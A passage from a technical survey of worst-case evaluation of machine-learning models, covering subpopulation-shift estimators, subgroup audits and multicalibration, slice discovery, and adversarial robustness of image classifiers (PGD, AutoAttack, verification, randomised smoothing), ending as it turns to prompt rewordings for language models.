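They then correct for mistakes in μ̂ by adding the average difference between actual and predicted error on the flagged cases. If μ̂ predicts 20% error on those cases and the actual rate is 24%, the correction adds four percentage points. Finally, they repeat the procedure with the parts of the data in different roles and average the results. They prove that the corrected estimate converges at the usual 1/√n rate even if μ̂ converges more slowly.

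The corrected estimate is essentially the observed error on the flagged cases. If μ̂ flags the wrong cases, the estimate tends to be too low, because no subpopulation of that size chosen using Z has a true error above W_α. A poor second model can therefore make the first look safer than it is. For α*, Li and colleagues use the uncorrected predictions, so mistakes in μ̂ affect the certificate directly.

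Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, proposed a similar estimator that can also hold the distribution of some variables fixed while others shift. They say it corrects for the bias from the machine-learning stage, but Li and colleagues argue that it fails to correct for errors in the cutoff η, which it estimates separately, and that the published proof is wrong. Even if the proof is flawed, the practical effect may be small, because the true cutoff minimises the formula above, and near a minimum a small error in η hardly changes the result.

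### Results on real data

Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose can differ tenfold between patients. Li and colleagues compared four models that predict the dose, using data on 4,788 patients, with Z set to all the models' inputs. Earlier work had found that linear regression was as accurate on average as more complex methods. Li and colleagues found that it also did about as well as the other models on the worst subpopulations, down to α = 5%, which is a reason to prefer the simpler model.

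But for all four models, the loss (here, the squared error in the square root of the dose) was up to six times as high on the worst 5% as on average. The recorded inputs may not determine the right dose for these patients, which would explain why such different models all did badly on them.

In the other test, the models had to sort satellite photographs into 62 types of land use. Li and colleagues compared three standard networks with a version of CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. They measured worst-case loss on photographs from the same years as the training data, then accuracy on photographs from 2016 to 2018.

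| Model | Average loss, familiar years | Accuracy, familiar years | Accuracy, 2016–2018 | Accuracy in Africa, 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 2.78 | 61% | 56% | 38% |
| DenseNet, standard training | 2.78 | 61% | 53% | 33% |
| DenseNet, training for new sources | 2.44 | 59% | 51% | 31% |
| DPN-68 | 2.75 | 61% | 53% | 31% |

A developer choosing by average loss would have picked the second DenseNet, which was the least accurate on later photographs. CLIP had the lowest worst-case loss when Z consisted of metadata such as location and cloud cover.

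This is encouraging, but it is one choice among four models, and earlier research had found that CLIP-based models do well on this dataset. The loss also penalises confident mistakes heavily, so some of CLIP's advantage may come from being less confident when it is wrong. In Africa, CLIP's loss was 3.08 and the standard DenseNet's was 5.41, although their accuracies differed by only five points.

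Subbaswamy and colleagues checked their estimator against a second hospital. Their model diagnosed sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and they asked how its accuracy would change if doctors ordered a certain lab test more or less often for the same patients. At the first hospital, 11% of patients had the test, compared with 23% at the second. The estimated worst-case accuracy for a subpopulation with a 23% test rate roughly matched the model's actual accuracy at the second hospital. However, only 2.1% of patients at the first hospital had sepsis, so a match in accuracy doesn't show that the method would have predicted how many sepsis cases the model missed.

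Subbaswamy and colleagues also point out that the method can only reweight the kinds of cases already in the data. Emergency department records, for example, can't show how well a model will work in intensive care, where different things happen to patients.

### Choosing the attributes

The most important decision is what to include in Z. For Model A, the command recogniser, the worst-case error at α = 10% is 34% if Z is the speaker's accent. If Z only separates morning from evening recordings, with the same mix of accents in each, the worst-case error is 7%, the same as the average. When Z has too few attributes, each cell mixes inputs the model handles well with inputs it handles badly, and averaging over the cell hides the failure.

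Adding every available attribute causes the opposite problem. If Z contains the whole input and the correct label, there is nothing left to average over, and the worst subpopulation is just a collection of the model's mistakes. For a model with overall error e, W_α is e/α if α is larger than e, and 100% otherwise. A model that is right on 90% of cases has a worst-case error of 100% at α = 10%. For larger α, the metric ranks models exactly as average accuracy does, so it tells us nothing new. Kearns and colleagues make a similar objection to demanding fairness for every possible group, since any imperfect classifier is unfair to the set of people it misclassifies. (OODSelect also searches over individual cases, but it looks for a pattern that holds across many models.)

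Using all the inputs without the label, as in the Warfarin test, is a compromise. The cells are narrow enough to reveal unusual combinations of inputs, but the worst share will include people whose outcomes nobody could predict from those inputs. In the satellite test, adding the label to the metadata made the worst-case loss much higher for every model. Including the label is useful if some types of land use could become more common, but otherwise it mainly picks out the hard categories.

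It seems best to include the attributes whose mix could plausibly change once the model is in use, and to choose them and α before seeing the results. For Warfarin, Li and colleagues suggest an α of 5%, because that is the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

### Auditing every group of a given type

Kearns and colleagues instead check every group that a chosen type of rule can define, such as all combinations of recorded attributes or all thresholds on weighted sums of them. For each group, they multiply the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population. The classifier passes if no product exceeds a limit γ. They treat false positive rates similarly. Weighting by size keeps tiny, noisy groups from dominating, but it also makes the test lenient towards small groups. A 20-point difference for 5% of people counts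 the same as a two-point difference for 50%.

The amount of data needed is manageable because it grows with the number of attributes, not the far larger number of groups. Finding the worst group is harder. Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants, but 80% of a group that makes up a fifth of them. It then accepts 42.5% of everyone else. Guessing "accepted" for members of the group and "rejected" for everyone else is right 62% of the time, instead of 50%. So an auditor who finds such a group has also found a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions better than chance. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding such a group and finding such a rule are essentially equivalent problems. The same search can find groups with high error if we replace "accepted" with "the model was wrong".

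Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can always find such a rule, even for simple combinations of yes-or-no attributes. In practice, Kearns and colleagues used ordinary regression to search a dataset on communities and crime for unfairly treated groups defined by 18 attributes. An auditor can confirm a group found this way on new data, but if the search finds nothing, a badly treated group may still exist.

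Under a standard assumption from cryptography, Hsu and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can give a useful guarantee for groups defined by a threshold on a weighted sum of attributes, even if the attributes follow a bell curve. They give an approximate algorithm for the special case where the threshold passes through the centre of the data. But each of those groups contains exactly half the population, so the algorithm can't directly find a small minority. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends the hardness results to this special case. The extended hardness result and the algorithm are compatible because an approximate algorithm's running time can rise very steeply with the precision required.

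A related standard, multicalibration, applies to models that predict probabilities. Among all patients with a predicted risk of 30%, about 30% should have the outcome, and the same should hold among older patients, patients of one clinic, and every other group in the class. Multicalibration is different from accuracy. If half the patients in every group have the outcome, a model that always predicts 50% is multicalibrated, even though it can't distinguish patients who will have the outcome from those who won't.

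Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, proves that for some classes of groups it is computationally easier to train a multicalibrated model than to measure how far an existing model is from being multicalibrated. A regulator checking somebody else's model has to do the harder task. The paper's general method for measuring the error repeatedly searches for the group that best fits a weighted set of cases. If the model gives 20 risk scores, this takes 2²⁰ searches, or about a million. A stricter version of the standard, which lets the auditor pick a different group for each score, needs only 40 searches but more data. A model that passes the stricter version also passes the ordinary one, so a regulator with enough data could use it instead.

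Experiments often still evaluate models on a fixed list of groups. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) uses interpretable groups defined by recorded attributes, and describes this as common practice. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) report in *MCGrad* that Meta uses their training method, which doesn't require a list of groups, in hundreds of models. But an outsider can't infer from the training method how well calibrated a model is on a particular group.

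### Slice discovery

Photographs and texts often come without recorded attributes to search over. Slice discovery methods instead search held-out data for groups in an embedding, a list of numbers for each input that places similar inputs close together. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines the aim as finding a slice of the data where the model's loss is clearly above average and whose members have enough in common for a person to interpret the slice.

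*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduced a simple method called PlaneSpot. It reduces the model's internal representation of each image to two numbers, appends the model's confidence in the correct class as a third, and groups the images into clusters. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, and a person looks at the top clusters and tries to describe them. *Domino* (2022) uses an embedding trained on images and text together, so it can also suggest descriptions.

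A high error rate within a discovered slice is weak evidence of a real failure. Plumb and colleagues give the example of a model that is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that searches for errors might return only the other 10%, and someone looking at that slice would conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people.

Plumb and colleagues measured how often the methods are right by planting failures in models. They generated images of simple shapes and trained models to detect squares, mislabelling certain combinations so that the models would fail on them. They then counted how many planted failures each method found, and how many of the returned slices matched no planted failure. They repeated the first count on real photographs, again with planted failures.

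| Method | Planted failures found, synthetic images | False discoveries, synthetic images | Planted failures found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The best method missed about half of the planted failures in photographs, even though Plumb and colleagues had relaxed the criteria for a match. All the methods did worse when a model had several failures. The low false discovery rates may not hold for photographs, because a model trained on photographs also has weaknesses that nobody planted. A slice that matches no planted failure could therefore be either a mistake or a real weakness.

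*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested natural failures instead. The researchers showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or a giraffe. The students described the kind of image on which they thought the model did badly. The researchers then collected up to 40 images that matched each description, whether or not the model had got them right. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that type of object.

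Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images, 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino's slices and 49% for PlaneSpot's, compared with 35% when the students saw a random selection of errors. Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The matching images came from the same pool that the methods had searched, so some of the errors that suggested a description may also have helped confirm it. The rates could be lower on new photographs.

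Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when they fitted most of the images in a slice. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% for all the slices from Domino and PlaneSpot. The three students who saw a given slice all agreed on what it showed only a quarter of the time.

Before acting on a discovered slice, developers should write down a description of it, collect new cases that fit the description without looking at the model's answers, and compare accuracy on them with accuracy on other new cases. The slice is then a named group, and its measured accuracy has the same kind of sampling error as any other group's. If accuracy is no lower on the cases that fit, testing several more descriptions on the same new cases brings back the risk of finding a failure by chance.

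More recent work has broadened these methods but hasn't settled how to evaluate them. According to *HiBug2* (2025), evaluation has no standard process, partly because people describe the same images differently. In one of its experiments, fixing a model's errors on one slice also raised accuracy on other slices that shared an attribute with it, so several discovered slices may reflect the same fault. *GH-ESD* (2025) extends slice discovery to models that locate or outline individual objects, and adds a benchmark with labelled slices for that task. *CB-SLICE* (2026) measures how many of the ten most typical cases in a discovered slice belong to a known one. This tests whether a method can rediscover known failures, but not whether the other slices it finds are real failures.

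*AIA²* (Rao, Han and Huang, 2026) tests slices by how useful they are for training. Its method clusters texts by their meaning and the model's predictions, then has a language model write extra training examples for labels that are rare within a cluster. The method doesn't use the datasets' recorded groups, such as the disaster that a tweet is about, so the researchers use those groups to measure the results. On five datasets, the score on the worst recorded group was 0.3 to 1.5 points higher than with the best competing method. The improvement is small, but it suggests that the clusters capture something useful about the model's weaknesses. It doesn't show whether any particular cluster is a real failure.

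## Worst-case accuracy over small changes to an input

A model can classify an input correctly and still fail on a slightly altered copy of it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for this kind of failure, includes a network with standard training that classifies 94.78% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy falls to 0% when an opponent can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see.

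### The definition and an equivalent form

Let d(x, x′) be the distance between an input x and an altered version x′, and let ε be the largest distance that counts as near. Worst-case neighbourhood accuracy, or robust accuracy, is

Rob_ε(f) = Pr[f(x′) = y for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε].

For images, d is usually the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single colour value, or the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. For text, the neighbourhood can be a set of rewordings instead.

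We score each test input 1 if the model is right everywhere in the input's neighbourhood and 0 if it is wrong anywhere, then average the scores. The metric is therefore an average of minimums, which can be lower than the minimum of the averages. Suppose a model fails on one photograph only when it is brightened and on another only when it is darkened. Applying the same change to both causes at most one error, so the minimum of the averages is 50%. The average of the minimums is 0%, because we can brighten the first photograph and darken the second.

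Rob_ε(f) also fits the formula that all four metrics share, as the lowest accuracy over the distributions we can produce by moving each input at most ε and keeping its label. The proof has two parts:

- The opponent can move every input that has an error in its neighbourhood to that error. Accuracy on the resulting distribution is exactly Rob_ε(f), so the lowest accuracy can't be higher than that.
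- No permitted move causes an error on an input whose whole neighbourhood is safe, so the lowest accuracy can't be below Rob_ε(f) either.

*Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a similar short proof, *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) states the result for classifiers, and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) has a more general version. They call this family of distributions an ∞-Wasserstein ball. The result means the metric also covers a kind of distribution shift. If a new camera changes every photograph by less than ε, and nothing else about the data changes, accuracy can't fall below Rob_ε(f).

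### The linear case

For a linear classifier we can calculate the metric exactly. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x + b, and the label y is +1 or −1. An input's margin is m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the classifier is right. A change δ lowers the margin by at most ε‖w‖\*, where ‖w‖\* is the dual norm of the weights, meaning the largest value that w·δ can take when δ has length 1. So an input survives when

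m > ε‖w‖\*.

If ε limits the change to each coordinate, the worst change moves every coordinate by the full ε in the harmful direction, and the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. If ε limits the ℓ2 distance, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of w.

Suppose the weights are (1, 2) and four test inputs have margins of 0.2, 0.6, 1.5 and 2.4. The dual norm of the weights is 1 + 2 = 3, so if each coordinate can change by up to 0.3, an input needs a margin above 0.9 to stay correctly classified under every allowed change. Only the last two inputs meet this condition, so accuracy falls from 100% on the original inputs to 50% in the worst case. For example, if b is zero, the input (0.2, 0.2) has a margin of 0.6. Moving it to (−0.1, −0.1) changes its score to −0.3, so it is misclassified.

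| ε | Margin needed | Inputs that survive | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 0 | 0% |

The score means little without its ε, so it's helpful to report several values.

Applying the limit to each input separately also affects the score. If the opponent only had to keep the *average* distance within 0.3, they could leave the safest input alone and move the third one further. The first three inputs fail after moves of just over 0.07, 0.2 and 0.5, which add up to less than the total of 1.2 allowed, so accuracy would be 25%. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* proves that limiting only the average never gives the model a better score than limiting each input.

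The linear case also helps explain why imperceptible changes can lower accuracy so much. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers. Suppose a linear classifier gives each number a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one number by 8/255, which is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the score by only about 0.0003, but changing all 3,072 by that amount in the harmful directions moves it by about 0.96.

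### Bounds from search and from proof

In a neural network, the most harmful direction of change varies from input to input, so no simple formula gives the worst case. Trying every altered image is infeasible, because one CIFAR-10 image has about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered versions, with 17 possible values for each of its 3,072 numbers. Even deciding whether any of them causes an error is NP-complete for common types of network, so computer scientists don't expect to find a method that is always fast.

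Evaluators therefore approximate worst-case accuracy in two ways. Searching for errors gives an upper bound, because the search may miss some. Trying to prove that a neighbourhood contains no errors gives a lower bound, because the proof method may fail even when there are none. If a search finds errors near 400 of 1,000 test images and the proof method verifies that there are none near another 350, worst-case accuracy on those 1,000 images is between 35% and 60%.

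The bounds can be much closer than that. For one small network on RobustBench, a search found no small change that causes an error on 32.64% of the CIFAR-10 test images, and a proof shows that none exists for 32.24%. That leaves about 40 of the 10,000 images undecided. But the network's developers trained it to be easy to verify, and it classifies only 44.73% of the original images correctly.

### Projected gradient search

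The usual search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, describe it for CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the image's neighbourhood.
2. Calculate how the model's loss changes with each colour value.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
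4. Pull any value that is now more than ε from the original back to the limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

Each round replaces the current change δ with proj(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at the altered image. For a linear classifier, the harmful direction is the same everywhere, so enough steps always reach the worst point. In a neural network, the search can get stuck at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though the network misclassifies another point in the neighbourhood.

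Each step of the search takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. With 40 steps, testing 10,000 images takes 400,000 of each, whereas measuring ordinary accuracy takes 10,000 forward passes. This amount of compute is manageable for most models. Adversarial training requires more, because developers run such a search during training and teach the model to classify the altered images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a 10-step search makes each round of training take nine times as much compute.

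### AutoAttack

PGD's result depends on the step size, the number of steps and the loss, so two research groups could get different scores for the same model. AutoAttack standardises the search by running four attacks, and it counts an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients.

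*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, demonstrates the difference on 50 CIFAR-10 images. A basic PGD search leaves one model with 58% accuracy, and two of AutoAttack's four searches reduce that to 52%, or three more errors. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, accuracy on the full test set usually differs by about one percentage point between a 40-step PGD search and AutoAttack, and PGD takes much less compute. Some researchers reduce the compute AutoAttack needs. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), for example, leaves out one attack and tests on a quarter of the images, and its scores are about half a point above the leaderboard's.

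AutoAttack still misses some errors, so RobustBench also records the lowest score found for each model. One defence scores 71.28% under AutoAttack and 64.20% under a stronger search. Another, MeanSparse, falls from 75.28% to 73.10%, which moves it from first place to second. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still describes MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, based on the 75.28% score.

### Defences that only defeated the search

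Many early defences for image classifiers scored well because the searches for inputs that caused errors were weak. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They found that seven relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, which gave the search no useful direction to follow but left the errors in place. Their attacks defeated six of these seven defences completely and one partially.

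For example, suppose a defence rounds every colour value to one of a few levels before classifying the image. A tiny change usually leaves the rounded values the same, so the gradient is zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. But a slightly larger change can still move many values to the next level and cause an error. Athalye and his co-authors got around such defences by ignoring the rounding when they calculated the gradient. An attack based on the same idea produced the lower score for MeanSparse.

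The problem continued after 2018. RobustBench lists four defences from 2019 and 2020 with ordinary accuracy between 89% and 94% and worst-case accuracy between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than no defence. To make such failures rarer, RobustBench generally accepts only models that have usable gradients, use no randomness and don't run an optimisation for each input. These restrictions make the scores more reliable but exclude some defences that might work.

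Evaluators can also test the search by raising ε. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an opponent with ε = 0.5 can turn every photograph into the same plain grey square. The model then gives one answer for all of them, so its accuracy on ten equally common classes can't exceed 10%. If the measured accuracy is still 40%, the search has failed to find the worst-case changes.

### Exact verification

A proof avoids this problem because it covers every point in the neighbourhood, including those that a search would miss. Many networks consist of units that output zero if their input is negative and pass it on unchanged if it is positive. Once we fix which units output zero, the network is linear, and we can solve for the worst-case input. An exact verifier divides the neighbourhood into such cases and checks each one. The number of cases can double with every unit whose input could be either negative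 or positive, so 50 such units can produce about 10¹⁵ cases.

Verifiers save time by calculating rough bounds first, which are often enough to decide an image without any splitting. However, these bounds can be very loose. Suppose part of a network calculates h − h + 0.5, where h lies between −1 and 1. The result is always 0.5, but a method that tracks only ranges treats the two copies of h as unrelated and gives a range of −1.5 to 2.5, so it can't prove that the result is positive. These errors build up from layer to layer. For large networks, exact verification usually runs out of time, and the undecided images count as failures in the lower bound.

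### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing scales better because it treats the network as a black box. It replaces the original classifier f with a smoothed one, g, which adds random noise to the input many times and gives the answer that f gives most often. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If f gives the leading answer with probability p > ½, then g's answer can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

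R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, the certified radius is about 0.5. With p = 97.7%, it is about 1.

The formula works because moving the input a short distance shifts the distribution of its noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. The vote changes fastest when a flat boundary separates the two answers, as in a linear classifier. Even then, the input has to move by R before the leading answer's share falls to one half.

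Evaluators can't calculate p exactly, so they estimate a lower bound from samples, and the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. This requires many runs of the network for each image. If the network gives the same answer for all of 100,000 noisy copies, the 99.9% lower bound on p is about 99.993%, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Certifying a larger radius requires more samples or more noise, and more noise makes the images harder to classify. The number of runs per image also limits how many images researchers can test. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) certifies 250 ImageNet images, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 points.

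Recent versions first pass each noisy image through a diffusion model, which removes noise so that an ordinary classifier can classify the image. The cleaned images still differ from the classifier's training data, which is an input shift. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle this shift. On CIFAR-10, this training raises certified accuracy by 2.7 points at a radius of 0.75 and 3.8 points at a radius of 1, which made it the best method at both radii when the paper appeared.

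The certificate applies only to g and does not cover f on its own. It is also poorly suited to limits on each colour value. To cover changes of up to 8/255 in each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, smoothing would have to certify an ℓ2 radius of 8/255 × √3072, or about 1.74. For changes of up to 4/255 in each value of an ImageNet photograph, the radius would have to be more than 6.

### The best scores

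The RobustBench figures here are from spring 2026. The leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model under the ℓ∞ limit comes from Bartoldson and colleagues. Its top ImageNet model has a worst-case accuracy of 59.68%, but *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% for a model that isn't on the leaderboard. Both evaluations used the same attack and the same number of images, 5,000.

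Certified scores are harder to compare because methods use different distances. A network design called SortNet reached about 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ limit in 2022. That year, Carlini and others used smoothing with a diffusion model to certify 71% of ImageNet images within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5. Newer methods may have passed these scores.

| Data and limit | Model | Ordinary accuracy | Worst-case accuracy | Type of bound |
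|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Standard training | 94.8% | 0% | Search |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Best on RobustBench | 93.7% | 73.7% | Search |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | SortNet | 55% | 40% | Proof |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | Best on RobustBench | 95.5% | 85.0% | Search |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Standard training | 76.5% | 0% | Search |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Best on RobustBench | 78.6% | 59.7% | Search |
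| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | Search |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion model | 83% | 71% | Proof |

The two scores of 71% on ImageNet are not equivalent. An ℓ2 distance of 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph, changes each colour value by only about 0.3 of a step, while the ℓ∞ limit allows four steps. Small differences at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard also mean little. The best two ImageNet models are 0.12 points apart, or six images out of 5,000.

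The large gains have come from scale. Wang and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on over a billion images, using about 12 times as much compute as the previous best model. They trained it only against ℓ∞ changes, yet it also classified 70.4% of images correctly under an ℓ2 limit of 2, which suggests that some of the robustness carries over to other kinds of change. Bartoldson and colleagues are less optimistic about scale on CIFAR-10. They extrapolated from a series of training runs to predict that accuracy would level off near 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time.

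Robust models are usually less accurate on unchanged inputs than standard models. In Bunzel's comparison of 186 robust models, their accuracy was on average 3.5 to 17.5 points lower than that of standard models of the same or a similar design, depending on the dataset and the limit on input changes.

### Whether the neighbourhood contains the right inputs

The definition assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout the neighbourhood, but a permitted change can turn a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that their best model got wrong after AutoAttack had altered them. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the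 people made the same mistake as the model, because the altered image showed a recognisable object of the wrong class.

If people got all the other test images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling for networks. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The three people were all members of the research team, so these numbers are rough. They also don't measure people's own worst case, since the attack was designed to cause errors in the network. But people scored 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack made the images harder for them too. The problem may get worse as models improve, because earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more often than attacks on ordinary ones.

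*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) distinguishes two definitions of worst-case accuracy. The usual one compares the model's answers throughout an input's neighbourhood with that input's original label. The alternative compares each answer with the true label at that point, so it doesn't penalise a model for changing its answer when the true label changes. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the true label is the input's sign. A classifier that predicts the sign is always correct, but when inputs can change by up to ε = 0.3, its worst-case accuracy is only 70% under the usual definition, because 30% of inputs lie within 0.3 of zero. Under the alternative it is 100%. Evaluators rarely use the alternative because they would need to know the true label of every altered input.

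The neighbourhood also leaves out many harmless changes. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt sideways by one pixel can change some colour values from almost black to almost white, far more than 8 steps, though people would still describe the photograph the same way. Rotation has the same effect, so a high worst-case score doesn't guarantee that the model can handle a tilted camera.

Adversarial training may not help a model handle bad weather. Croce and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The standard model classified 74.4% of them correctly, while three models with adversarial training scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable test for adversarial training, which does help on average across the various kinds of image damage. Still, the model with the highest RobustBench score for such damage, 92.8%, came from separate research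 on compressing networks.

Finally, natural data may never contain the worst case. For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, the worst permitted change moves the score by 0.96. Changing each colour value by a random amount within the same limit typically moves the score by about 0.01, because the harmful and helpful changes mostly cancel. An image with a margin of 0.5 therefore counts as a failure under the worst-case metric, even though random noise within the limit would practically never cause the error.

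### Opponents and fragile features

This objection has less force if somebody is trying to cause errors. A person who wants to get a banned picture past a filter will search for a change that works rather than add random noise. If the filter's worst-case accuracy is 70%, they can succeed on at most 30% of pictures with changes within ε. Croce and colleagues list security among the reasons to study these small changes. However, a real attacker isn't limited to changes within ε. They might crop the picture or cover part of it, so the guarantee is useful only where small changes are the main threat, for instance because a person would notice larger ones.

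Worst-case accuracy can also reveal a dependence on fragile features when nobody is attacking the model. Suppose two linear classifiers label every test image correctly with a margin of 0.5. The first uses one clear feature with a weight of 1, and the second adds up 3,072 faint features with weights of size 0.01. Changing each feature by up to 8/255 lowers the margin by at most 0.03 for the first and 0.96 for the second. Both therefore have an average accuracy of 100%, but worst-case accuracy is 100% for the first and 0% for the second. The faint features could easily disappear with a new camera or a different file format.

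A robust model does not necessarily classify images the way people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested this with four robust ImageNet models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which made two of the models confidently give different answers, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two answers. Each model agreed with them about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%), while the majority view of other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time.

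The average agreement over the four models has to be about 50%, because a person who agrees with one of the two models must disagree with the other. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the pictures are artificial and the researchers selected them to be divisive. But it does show that a model can be robust to small changes and still make judgements that most people would reject.

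### Probabilistic robustness

Between the average case and the worst case, we can require the model to be right on *most* of the neighbourhood. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call this probabilistic robustness. Choose a distribution of random changes δ within the neighbourhood and a tolerance ρ. The metric is the share of test inputs for which the model is wrong on at most a fraction ρ of the changes:

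PR_ρ(f) = Pr over (x, y) of { Pr over δ [f(x + δ) ≠ y] ≤ ρ }.

Suppose a model is right on four original images but wrong on 0%, 0.5%, 3% and 40% of the random changes to each.

| Measure | Images that count as right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The first | 25% |
| ρ = 1% | The first two | 50% |
| ρ = 5% | The first three | 75% |
| Average over random changes | Each in proportion | 89% |

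A tolerance of zero gives the worst case, except that it leaves out errors so isolated that a random change has no chance of hitting them. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the approach to control theory, where engineers often require a system to work with high probability rather than in every possible case.

Probabilistic robustness is easier to measure because random sampling is enough. If the model is right on 299 random changes in a row, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 1% of all such changes. Showing with the same confidence that it fails on less than one in a million takes about three million samples per image. Robey and colleagues found that training for probabilistic robustness needs considerably less computing than adversarial training, and *PRBench* (2025) compares training methods on this kind of robustness.

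The distribution chosen for δ matters as much as the value of ε. Small independent changes to each pixel model sensor noise reasonably well but model fog poorly, because fog changes neighbouring pixels together. High probabilistic robustness is also little assurance against an opponent. For the linear classifier with 3,072 faint features and margins of 0.5, probabilistic robustness is practically 100% at any tolerance we could test by sampling, yet an opponent who knows the weights can cause an error on every image.

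## Rewordings, changed formats and repeated runs of language models

Language models can also fail on inputs close to ones they handle well, but closeness is harder to define for text than for images. Slightly changing a pixel's colour rarely changes what a photograph shows, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. "Take the tablets before meals" and "take the tablets after meals" differ by one word and give opposite instructions. "Cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" share only the word "my" but ask for the same thing.

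A numerical limit on distance therefore doesn't work. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) collected paraphrases of requests to chatbots. The number of word changes needed to turn one paraphrase into another averaged 72% of their length. A limit that allowed so many changes would also let in countless sentences with other meanings.

Evaluators list or generate a neighbourhood of variants for each test input, such as rewordings, other layouts, reordered answer options or, for a model that uses software, renamed data fields. If each input has m versions, worst-case accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model is right on all m. As with a search for harmful pixel changes, this is only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy, because someone can always phrase the request another way.

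Many studies instead report the model's average accuracy on the single wording where it does worst. This can be higher than worst-case accuracy, because different wordings may cause errors on different questions. This lowest average is useful to a developer who will choose one wording for everybody, but worst-case accuracy is more relevant if users phrase their own questions.

### Checking that the meaning stays the same

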